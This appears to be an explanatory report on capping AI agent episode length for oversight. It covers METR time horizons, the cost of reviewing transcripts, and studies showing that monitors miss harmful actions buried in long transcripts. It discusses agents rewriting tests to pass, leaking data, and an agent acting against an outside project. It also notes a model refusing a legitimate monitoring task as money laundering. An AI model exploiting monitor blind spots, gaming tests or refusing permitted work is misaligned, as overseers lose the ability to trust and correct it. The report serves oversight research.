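# Short agent episodes and the monitoring and auditing of AI agents

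## What is a short agent episode, and why might it be easier to oversee?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task through many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An episode is one bounded run of an agent. It starts when the agent gets its instructions and ends when the agent stops and the system discards its working context, which is the text available to the model as it works. Developers can cap episodes by enforcing a limit on how much the agent does before it has to stop, then review the run and start afresh. Short episodes appeal to people worried about unobserved agents because humans or monitoring models can perhaps check everything the agent did, and hidden plans or collusion between agents have little time to develop.

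Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the code for the tax calculation, opens two files, runs the shop's tests and sees one fail. It reasons that the discount function adds tax to a price that already includes it, deletes a line, runs the tests again, writes a short summary and stops. This whole run is one episode. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results its tools returned. The transcript is the stored record of the trajectory that a reviewer reads. It can leave out parts of the trajectory, for example if the shop logs the agent's commands but not its reasoning.

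If the agent had rewritten the failing test so that it passed, and left the double tax in place, a monitor might have caught it. A monitor is a model or classifier that reads an agent's activity, sometimes while the agent is still working, and flags what looks wrong. An audit might also have caught it. An audit is a later, closer examination of finished episodes, often of a sample, such as twenty of the two hundred that the shop ran that month. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does something similar with its own test runs. Each run has a token limit and a time limit. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs.

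After the tax is fixed, the programmer asks the agent to fix an error in the shipping charges. If the agent starts this second job without the working context from the first, that is a reset. Persistent state is anything that outlasts an episode and can influence a later one, such as a memory store, a message to another agent, a note in the project folder, or the corrected tax code. Compaction differs from a reset because the episode continues. When space runs short, the system replaces the agent's earlier context with a summary, and the agent keeps working with the information in that summary.

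Researchers use the term "AI control" for safeguards meant to work even if the agent is not aligned with its developers' aims. An engineer applying this approach to the shop assumes that the agent might try to leak customers' card numbers, and works out whether the cap, the monitor and the audit would stop it.

### Four things called length

People who write about agents measure the length of an episode in at least four units, which the tax bug can illustrate with invented figures. The human task time is 40 minutes, which is how long a competent programmer who had never seen the shop's code would need to fix the bug. The agent might finish in six minutes of clock time; METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent takes 15 steps, each made up of one action and the result that comes back. The trajectory runs to 8,000 tokens, the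 word fragments that language models read and write, or about 6,000 English words.

Each of these quantities can change without the others. If the shop's tests take two hours to run, clock time rises sharply, but a reviewer has almost nothing more to read. If the agent prints the full sales log, a single step adds tens of thousands of tokens. If the programmer wrote the tax code herself last month, she needs five minutes for a job that would take a stranger 40, but the agent's run is the same either way. Human task time is a property of the job, while episode length, in the sense that matters for a cap, is how much the agent does in one episode, measured in steps, tokens or clock time.

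Clock time also adds up across agents working in parallel. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one "agent workday". According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), use at the company rose from 0.5 to 5.7 such workdays per researcher per day. That is nearly 46 hours of agent work in 24 hours, which is possible because by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. The total gives some idea of how much work there is to oversee, but it doesn't show whether that work came in runs of ten minutes or ten hours.

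### METR's time horizon

The best-known figure for the length of agents' work is METR's time horizon, and it is in human task time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs an agent six times on each task. Then it fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's predicted chance of success as a function of how long the task takes a person. In symbols, for a task of human time *t*,

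P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the curve passes through 80%.

This procedure does not measure how long the agent ran. METR says explicitly that it does not, and it does not publish agents' run times, which vary with the provider and the set-up. An agent's run time can be shorter or longer than its time horizon. Agents are quick because they take fewer actions than people, look up less and often write code in one go. But Anthropic said in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts, while the longest horizon METR had measured by mid-January 2026 was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*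 (Cotra, 2026). Capping episodes at one hour of clock time therefore does not restrict an agent to tasks that take a person one hour, because an agent several times faster than a person would do several hours of human work before the cap stopped it.

METR also expects the parts of a long task to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Such work is awkward to split into short episodes.

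In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Cotra gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, from May.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
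| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | roughly 16 hours | | Faster, Please! |

The 80% horizons are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Combined with the 50% horizon of 16 hours in the table, this gives a β of 1. The curve then predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

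That last number is not very reliable. On 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To measure a model, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, and Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. Also, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest.

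On 20 November 2026 METR published an updated measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using tasks that are more open-ended and take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The May notice concerns the older task set, so it doesn't count against this result. The result does not extend to judgement, since METR also had models design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

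The horizon has been growing quickly on every version of the data. METR put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure, again as reported by Faisal, is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If agents' steps grew in proportion to human task time (a guess, since METR publishes no run times), a cap just large enough for the longest job a model can manage today would cover about a tenth of the longest job a model could manage a year from now.

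Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that this difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both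 are tenfold increases.

Agents do worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly have a clear test of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four human hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time would be somewhere around two hours on that work, far short of a week. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The gap between these results and METR's is too wide to be noise, but some of it comes from the choice of task, since researchers decide what to hand over and may hand over harder tasks as the models improve. For someone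 setting a cap, the in-house figures are probably the better guide to what agents finish unaided now, and METR's to how fast that is changing.

### Episodes in training and episodes at work

The word "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model's behaviour and adjusts the model towards whatever earned more reward. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actively punishes the model for not optimizing. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, that span is at most six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the training, and it may be much shorter. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that ends with a reward and that the developers choose to call an episode.

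An agent trained in short episodes may still learn to favor results that come after the episode ends. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day counting as an episode. If training pressure stops at the end of the day, the agent should learn to take the point. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) that Carlsmith describes, simple agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, did learn this. But some agents trained with Q-learning gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later episodes. A model may also learn a goal that extends beyond what training rewarded. For example, a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time.

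The caps discussed here apply to agents that developers have already trained and deployed. An episode in this setting is closer to Carlsmith's intuitive kind, with a boundary that somebody chose. Stopping the shop's agent after 50 steps limits what it can do this afternoon, but it doesn't change the goals the agent acquired in training, which may concern next week.

### The argument in four claims

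The case for short episodes consists of four claims, and some can be true when others are false. For example, a reviewer could read every word of the tax transcript and still miss the rewritten test.

1. **A reviewer can read a short trajectory in full.** The tax fix comes to 15 steps and about as many words as a long magazine article, so nobody has to skim it or pick out parts. The unit that counts is tokens. A cap in clock time secures this only indirectly, since a fast agent can produce far more text in an hour than a person can read in one.

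2. **Reviewers judge a short trajectory more accurately.** This applies to people and to monitors alike. One odd edit should stand out more among 15 steps than among 1,500, and the reviewer does not have to connect something at step 12 with something at step 1,100. Here the distance between related steps may matter as much as the sheer amount of text.

3. **A reset removes what has built up.** Over a long run an agent's context fills with its earlier reasoning, which might include a plan, a picture of what the monitor tends to flag, or an understanding with another agent. Discard the context, and the next episode starts without them. How much this achieves depends on what the boundary clears, and a cap on steps or tokens does not by itself settle that.

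4. **Each boundary gives a chance to stop.** When an episode ends, the agent is no longer in the middle of anything. The programmer can look at the result, change the instructions, give the next piece to a different agent or decline to start it. A job split into ten episodes has nine such points before it is finished, whereas a single run, and some now go on for days, has none unless somebody interrupts it.

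## How does the cost of review grow as episodes get longer?

Capping episode length does not reduce the amount of text a reviewer has to read. Suppose the online shop's agent runs 200 episodes in a month, each about as long as the tax fix. Together they contain 1.6 million tokens, or 1.2 million words, and a person reading 240 words a minute would need 83 hours to read them. If one agent did the same jobs in a single month-long episode, the transcript would still be about 1.6 million tokens. Short episodes may add to the total, because each new agent has to reopen files that an earlier one already read. So if a cap makes review less work, it must do so in some way other than reducing the amount of text.

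If review cost grows faster than episode length, it is probably because reviewers have to relate different parts of a transcript to one another. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a bottleneck at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, because the work requires scarce expertise and involves connecting events far apart in the record. An episode of 15 steps contains 105 pairs of steps, and an episode of 1,500 steps contains 1.1 million. Nobody considers every pair, but if a reviewer has to consider a fixed share of them, an episode ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

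### The cheapest episode length

Let *W* be the total amount of work and *L* the length of an episode, both in the same unit. There are then *W*/*L* episodes to review. For each one the reviewer spends an effort *a* on learning the task (what the agent had to do, and what a good result would look like), an effort *b* on reading each unit of text, and an effort *cL*² on connecting distant events. In total,

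cost = (*W*/*L*)(*a* + *bL* + *cL*²) = *W*(*a*/*L* + *b* + *cL*)

Reading takes *bW* effort in total, whatever the cap on episode length. With shorter episodes, the reviewer has more tasks to learn, which raises *a*/*L*, but fewer distant events to connect, which lowers *cL*. The sum of these two terms is smallest when they are equal, at *L* = √(*a*/*c*), where the total review effort per unit of work is *b* + 2√(*ac*).

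In an example with invented values, a reviewer takes 10 minutes to learn a task and 2 minutes to read a unit of 10,000 tokens, and *c* is 0.1 minutes. Review time per unit is then lowest when episodes are √(10/0.1) = 10 units long, or 100,000 tokens.

| Episode length | Learning the task | Reading | Connecting events | Minutes per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 12.1 |
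| 50,000 tokens | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 200,000 tokens | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1 million tokens | 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 12.1 |

A cap ten times too short is as wasteful here as one ten times too long. Small errors matter little, since halving or doubling the optimal length adds only an eighth to the review effort. Cutting an existing episode in two adds one more task to learn, which takes effort *a*, and removes half the connecting, which saves *cL*²/2. The cut therefore reduces the total effort when *L* is greater than √(2*a*/*c*), or about 140,000 tokens with these values. The tax fix, at 8,000 tokens, is far below that, so splitting it would only add to the reviewer's work.

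Two minutes for 10,000 tokens is skimming, or reading with a lot of help. At 240 words a minute, those 7,500 words take 31 minutes. Using 31 minutes instead of 2 doesn't change the best episode length, but review time per unit becomes 33 minutes at that length and 41 at the extremes, so a well-chosen cap saves a fifth of the time instead of two thirds. The more thoroughly people read, the smaller the share of review time a cap can save, which weakens the case for short episodes because that case starts from the prospect of reading everything.

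The formula also assumes that no connections cross the boundary between episodes, so a cap reduces the work of a full review only to the extent that the episodes are separate. If the shop's tenth episode builds on code written in the second, a reviewer can save time by ignoring the link, but that leaves something unchecked. A reviewer who follows all such links still has to work out how the pieces connect, whatever the cap, and also has to learn the task again for each episode.

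### How long people take

Some of the best figures on careful review come from research projects in which people label agents' mistakes. For *TRAIL* (2025), a dataset of agent errors, annotators needed 30 minutes for a record of an agent answering research questions and 40 minutes for one of an agent fixing software. Four rounds of verification at 20 minutes each brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. Reviewers work faster when a model has already marked possible errors. They took 20 to 30 minutes per record for *Counsel* (2026), where they judged errors that a model had flagged, and 8 to 12 minutes for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), where each record came with a model's verdict on what was wrong and where.

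The slowest reported reviews are of long sessions of ordinary computer use. *AgentHorizon* (2026) covers 850 trajectories that people, not agents, recorded on their own screens. The first review took 1.7 hours per trajectory, the second took 1.2 hours, and sorting the mistakes into categories took another 15 minutes. The recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each, so each minute of activity took about 16 minutes to review.

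These numbers can't be used to fit *a*, *b* and *c*, because the tasks and the help reviewers had differ between projects. They do suggest how long a record can get before people stop reading it unaided. The failed trajectories in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens, which would take nearly three and a half hours to read straight through. The research team judged that too slow and had Claude Opus 4.6 first propose likely trouble spots, which annotators could correct or discard. These trajectories were shorter on average than the 100,000-token optimum in the invented example.

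Spending time connecting events also does not guarantee an answer. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step at which a failed run first went wrong. In 310 pairs of independent judgements on the same run, the two students chose the same step 40% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. Some of the disagreement may arise because a failure can have more than one defensible cause. Even so, a manager who pays for one careful reading of a long run should expect that a second reader would fairly often reach a different conclusion.

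### Monitors that re-read the record

For an automated monitor the arithmetic is different. A monitor that checks a run while it is going on may read the whole record so far at each check, so that it can judge the latest actions in the light of the earlier ones. With a check every *k* tokens, it reads *k* tokens the first time, 2*k* the second, and so on up to the full length *N*. The sum is

total reading = *N*(*N*/*k* + 1)/2

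which grows with the square of *N*. For a run of 13 million tokens checked every 100,000, there are 130 checks and the monitor reads about 850 million tokens, 65 times the length of the record. A run twice as long would need about 3.4 billion.

Capping episode length greatly reduces the monitor's reading if the monitor starts from nothing in each episode. The total becomes *W*(*L*/*k* + 1)/2, which grows linearly with episode length. Splitting the 13 million tokens into episodes of one million cuts the reading from 850 million tokens to about 72 million. With episodes of 100,000 tokens, the monitor reads everything once. This saving is more certain than the one for human reviewers, because it follows from counting and doesn't depend on a guess about how hard it is to connect events.

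Developers have other ways to reduce the cost, though, most commonly caching, which lowers the price of repeated input. Caching saves a lot with agents, because an agent re-reads its context at every step, so a token that enters early is paid for again at every later step. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) simulated the costs of 600 published runs by coding agents and found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), against 4% for the average size of what the tools returned. But 98.6% of the input tokens came from a cache, and pricing all input tokens at the full rate overstated the cost about sevenfold.

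With **caching**, a model provider stores the computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this lowers the price of the repeated part to roughly a tenth. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) uses the same figure, and a price of 1.25 times the normal rate for text that enters the cache for the first time. At those prices, the monitor's 850 million tokens cost about as much as 100 million at the normal rate. The monitor still reads every word, but the cost still grows roughly with the square of the length, and the discount is easy to lose. In the same study, a computer-use agent kept only its ten latest screenshots, so from the tenth step on the images changed in every request and the cache stopped helping. According to *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), reuse ends at the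 first token that differs, so deleting or shortening an early part of the record means paying full price for everything after it.

**Summaries** reduce the quadratic growth itself. Suppose the monitor condenses each stretch of 100,000 tokens into 2,000 after checking it, then reads only the summaries and the newest stretch. The total it reads falls from 850 million tokens to about 30 million, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same gain for agents, whose later calls each process the short summary instead of the long original.

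A summary saves money only if the model will use it often enough. In the simplest case, Kumar's condition is that the number of remaining turns must exceed the summarising model's input price divided by the main model's price for cached text. If cached text costs $0.30 per million tokens, one remaining turn is enough for a summariser that costs $0.15, but one that costs $3 needs more than ten. In Kumar's simulations, handing tool outputs to a cheaper model raised the total cost in half of the settings, largely because the typical output was under 300 tokens, which left little to save.

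A summary can also leave out important details. Suppose the shop's agent copies a customer file at step 12 for no obvious reason, then sends an email with an attachment at step 1,100. A reviewer who reads only "inspected customer data, no problems" can't connect the two. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a system that rewrote its notes and cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step.

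**Incremental reading** avoids both re-reading and free-form summaries. Pakhomov and Nijkamp built a program that reads an agent's record once, as it grows, and keeps a running table of the goal, the files touched, the unfinished tool calls, the errors and the costs. They tested it on 12 real sessions with questions such as which files the agent had touched. Models that read a compact page made from the table scored 0.85 to 0.87. When the same models read the end of the raw record up to a fixed limit, they scored about 0.48 or slightly less and used 14 to 15 times as many input tokens. With the raw record, they scored 0.83 on the question about the user's latest request but at most 0.20 on the one about files, because most of the evidence came before the part they read.

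Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that they wrote the questions to match the fields in the table, so the accuracy gap overstates the method's advantage. The cost saving is more likely to carry over, but only for questions chosen in advance. A running table of files will show that the agent opened the customer list, but not that its stated reason was odd, unless the table has a column for that. A reviewer with a new question can follow the program's pointers back to the original text, but this costs as much as reviewing without the table.

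Companies also reduce the work of review by checking most activity only lightly. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe how Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one on the small part that the first check flagged. They recommend that businesses do something similar with agents, giving an agent that checks loan applications more monitoring than one that summarises meetings. They argue that if a bank logged every model call and reasoning step, storing and processing the logs would be impractical even before anyone reviewed them.

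The 850 million tokens are best seen as the result of a careless design, since caching, summaries and running tables are available. A cap on episode length is another way to avoid it. A cap and caching both leave the monitor with the complete text of the episode it is judging, while summaries and running tables do not. Of the two, only a cap stops the reading from growing with the square of the total work. This comparison doesn't cover how well a monitor judges a long text that it has read in full.

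### A run of 13 million tokens

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now sometimes analyse far longer records than those they described a year ago. In 2025, the institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* described thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages, and institute staff systematically reviewed 6,390 of them for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A year later, Pilditch and colleagues analysed a single run of almost 13 million tokens.

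The run was a test of AI research ability by the CRUX initiative, whose researchers shared the record with Pilditch and colleagues. An agent received a research brief based on a finished but unpublished machine-learning paper and had to produce its own manuscript. The research problem was to detect, without seeing the right answers, when changes in the incoming data had made a classifier less accurate. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the orchestrator, planning the work and handing parts of it to sub-agents, which it started for particular jobs. The orchestrator made 554 tool calls, launched sub-agents 79 times and went through 8 compactions. A human operator sent it 57 messages, mostly to sort out permissions and other practical obstacles. The sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens.

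Thirteen million tokens are about 9.75 million words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 680 hours to read them, or 17 working weeks of 40 hours. This estimate is optimistic because much of the text is code and tool output, and because it allows no time to think about how the parts relate. The orchestrator's share alone would take about 75 hours. A cap of 100,000 tokens per episode would have split the run into 130 episodes, but reading them all would still take about 680 hours.

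Transect, the software that Pilditch and colleagues built, shows the reviewer a timeline of the run instead of the full text, with one position for each agent output. Some of its scanners copy facts already in the record, such as token use, compactions, operator messages and the launch of sub-agents, without using a model. Others use a language model to classify the activity. The reviewer sees all of these results side by side and can go from any label to the passage behind it. For this run, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs five times, reading the output in full along with up to three outputs on either side.

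The resulting picture would be hard to get from reading the run front to back. The agent first spent a long stretch setting up tools and permissions, then alternated between building benchmarks and testing methods, and ended in a loop of writing and self-review. Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 labelled "reflecting". A separate count found 14.5 million tokens of new work, of which self-review took 7.8 million, writing the manuscript 2.9 million, and developing ideas for a solution about 22,000. Pilditch and colleagues also checked the references and could not confirm 18 of the 46 in the agent's manuscript, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper on which the brief was based.

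It is less clear how far a reviewer can rely on such a map. The five passes gave the same research label to 82% of the outputs, but one model made all five and may repeat its own mistakes. Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels to compare them with and say that agreement does not establish correctness. They also did not measure how much time the software saves or what reviewers miss when they use it. The detailed labels cover the orchestrator, which wrote 11% of the text. For the sub-agents, the labels describe what the orchestrator asked them to do, which may not be what they did. This gap is serious for anyone looking for misconduct, but it matters less for the purpose here, which was to understand how the research had gone.

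The 79 sub-agent launches used 89% of the run's 13 million tokens, or roughly 146,000 tokens per launch on average, which is close to the best length in the invented example. In a sense, most of this run already consisted of short episodes, connected through shared files. Another scanner found 922 cases, spread over 131 sessions, in which one agent session had opened a file that another had written earlier. Two thirds of these cases involved the folder with the manuscript, and the software could not assign a purpose to 558 of the 922. A reviewer could read any one sub-agent's transcript in an afternoon or two and still not know where its contribution ended up.

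### Many runs and tired reviewers

METR has the opposite problem of many separate runs, with six per task and about 1,000 per model. The agents could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, including time to repair broken tasks, restart runs and check flagged ones. Unlike the shop, METR has to understand each task only once for six runs. This effectively divides *a* by six, and in the invented example it lowers the episode length that minimises total review effort from 100,000 tokens to about 41,000. Short episodes therefore suit organisations that give many agents the same job.

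Stopping agents is much quicker than finding out what they did. In a July 2026 test, an agent acted against a real software project outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but reviewing all 122 runs, with automated scanning and expert reading, continued over the following hours and days.

Each additional episode also requires another decision from a reviewer. Capping episodes at 100,000 tokens would split the 13-million-token run into 130 episodes to accept or reject, and capping them at 10,000 tokens would split it into 1,300. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that in this sort of work "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who approve one request after another stop looking closely. They lean towards accepting whatever an automated system proposes, especially when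 they have too much to take in, and over months they lose practice at the task they are judging. The paper is a position paper that draws on four decades of automation research and early studies of people who work with AI. It reports no new experiment and doesn't compare long episodes with short ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and the files they work on. In 80 of them, the user had switched to approving everything automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so even an alert user could not have made an informed choice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers can slide into approving everything well before anything visibly fails, which makes the problem hard for an organisation to notice.

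Some evidence points the other way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners did, but also interrupted their agents more often. The experienced users seem to have moved their attention from routine approvals to the moments when something looked wrong.

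Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue could affect safety. A guard program decides which of 125 actions by a coding agent go to a human. The human judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50, sending every action to the human let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 72% of all actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, even though the guard then let some through without review. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the percentages mean little outside the model. The general pattern follows from the assumption, because if attention runs out, each routine review leaves less of it for important ones. On the same curve, a reviewer who went through all 130 episodes in one stretch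 would reach the 20% floor at the ninetieth.

The comparison is a little unfair to short episodes. Turan's reviewer and most of the tired users approve single actions while the agent is still working, whereas the reviewer of a finished episode sees a complete piece of work. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend this second kind of review, which they call batch review. The agent finishes a logical unit and then presents all its changes together. Their advice favours episodes that end where a piece of work ends. If a cap stops the shop's agent after 50 steps, with the tax calculation half rewritten, the reviewer has to make a decision without a finished result to base it on.

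In the formula, the strain of making one more decision belongs in *a*, because the reviewer bears it once per episode, however short the episode is. If it raised *a* from 10 minutes to 40, the most efficient episode length would double to 200,000 tokens. Rest and variety would reduce the strain, and that length would fall again. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and splitting long or high-stakes reviews among several people. They also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A developer could also use planted errors to choose a cap on episode length, by putting the same errors into episodes of different lengths and counting how many the reviewers find per hour.

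## Do automated monitors miss more in longer transcripts?

A monitor is more likely to miss a harmful action when a lot of harmless work surrounds it. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors. The models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding as when the actions came on their own. This favours short episodes, because a monitor that starts afresh with each one never has to process that much text at once. Other tests give more mixed results, and in one, misconduct was easier to detect in longer runs. The effect of length depends largely on whether a longer run contains more signs of misconduct or just more text.

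### One harmful action in a long coding session

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. To make longer test cases, Martin and Roger put a single, plainly harmful command into a real, otherwise clean coding session. They also took shorter transcripts in which an agent does something dangerous less obviously and joined them to clean sessions. Both methods add harmless text around the same harmful action, so any fall in detection must come from the added text.

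Each monitor read the whole transcript and reported whether the agent had done anything harmful. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure the false-alarm rate more exactly, so comparing one model across transcript lengths is safer than comparing the three models with each other.

The multiples are hard to interpret without the miss rates on short transcripts. A monitor's misses can rise thirtyfold only if it missed at most one action in 30 to begin with, so the monitor with the largest multiple must have been almost perfect on the short transcripts. A twofold rise could start from a miss rate as high as 50%. In absolute terms, one monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the subtler actions when the dangerous transcript had 500,000 clean tokens before it and 100,000 after it. Opus 4.6 with extended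 reasoning also got worse, but by much less. The plainly harmful command was hardest to find in the middle of a transcript, and no monitor found it every time in the long transcripts.

Martin and Roger tried several remedies:

- **More reasoning** usually helped. The exceptions were Opus 4.6, which did not use the larger reasoning budget it had, and GPT-5.4, which gained nothing from one on the subtler actions.
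- **Reminders** after every tool call, telling the monitor what to look for, helped it find the plainly harmful command. They did not help with the subtler actions when there were 300,000 clean tokens on either side.
- **Fine-tuning** GPT-4.1 on transcripts of 65,000 tokens made it much better at finding commands like those in its training data, but not significantly better at the subtler task. Training on made-up business records, such as logs of spending approvals, made it worse at the subtler task.
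- **Repeated checks** during the run helped, because a harmful action is then still recent when the monitor reads it.

The models could identify the plainly harmful command if the transcript stopped right after it, which gave Martin and Roger the idea of reminders. A cap has a similar effect because it limits how much text comes before and after an action. These experiments are therefore good evidence that monitors judge short trajectories more accurately, at least when the misconduct is a single action. They don't cover misconduct spread over many steps, which Martin and Roger think could be even harder to detect.

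This weakness also appears in tasks other than monitoring. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave 18 models deliberately simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and kept the difficulty constant while the input grew. The models became less reliable, often unevenly.

### Suspicion of agents that did nothing wrong

Long transcripts can also make a monitor distrust agents that behaved well. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paranoid Monitors* with a task from SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated environments in which an agent has an ordinary job and may also have a hidden harmful one. The ordinary job was to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed her friends and pay them. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations, rated each trajectory from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. To spot a violation, a monitor had to check a recipient's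 address, match a person to a role, add up several payments or apply a spending restriction.

Yang and colleagues lengthened the trajectories from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, mainly by inserting searches of emails and files, and paired each bad trajectory with a clean copy that lacked only the violation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the suspicion gap, which is the difference between the average ratings of bad and clean trajectories, shrank to almost nothing above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated the clean trajectories as more suspicious than the bad ones. Changing the alarm threshold helps little in that situation, because the monitor flags roughly as many clean trajectories as bad ones at any threshold.

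The longer trajectories differed in more than length. In the test of recipients' addresses, inserted material made up 10% of trajectories of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens but 47% of those of 30,000 to 40,000, so a monitor might have reacted to odd, aimless searching rather than to length. In the test that required adding up payments, the inserted share stayed at about 10% or less at every length and the gap still collapsed, so the change in content can't fully explain the result. On roles and spending restrictions, Sonnet 4.5 was poor at telling bad trajectories from clean ones at every length, so a length cap would not fix the problem. A cap would not have helped Claude Haiku 4.5 with the payments either, because it refused to rate any of those trajectories up to 40,000 tokens and refused slightly less often on the longest ones. It apparently took the question as a request for help with money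 laundering.

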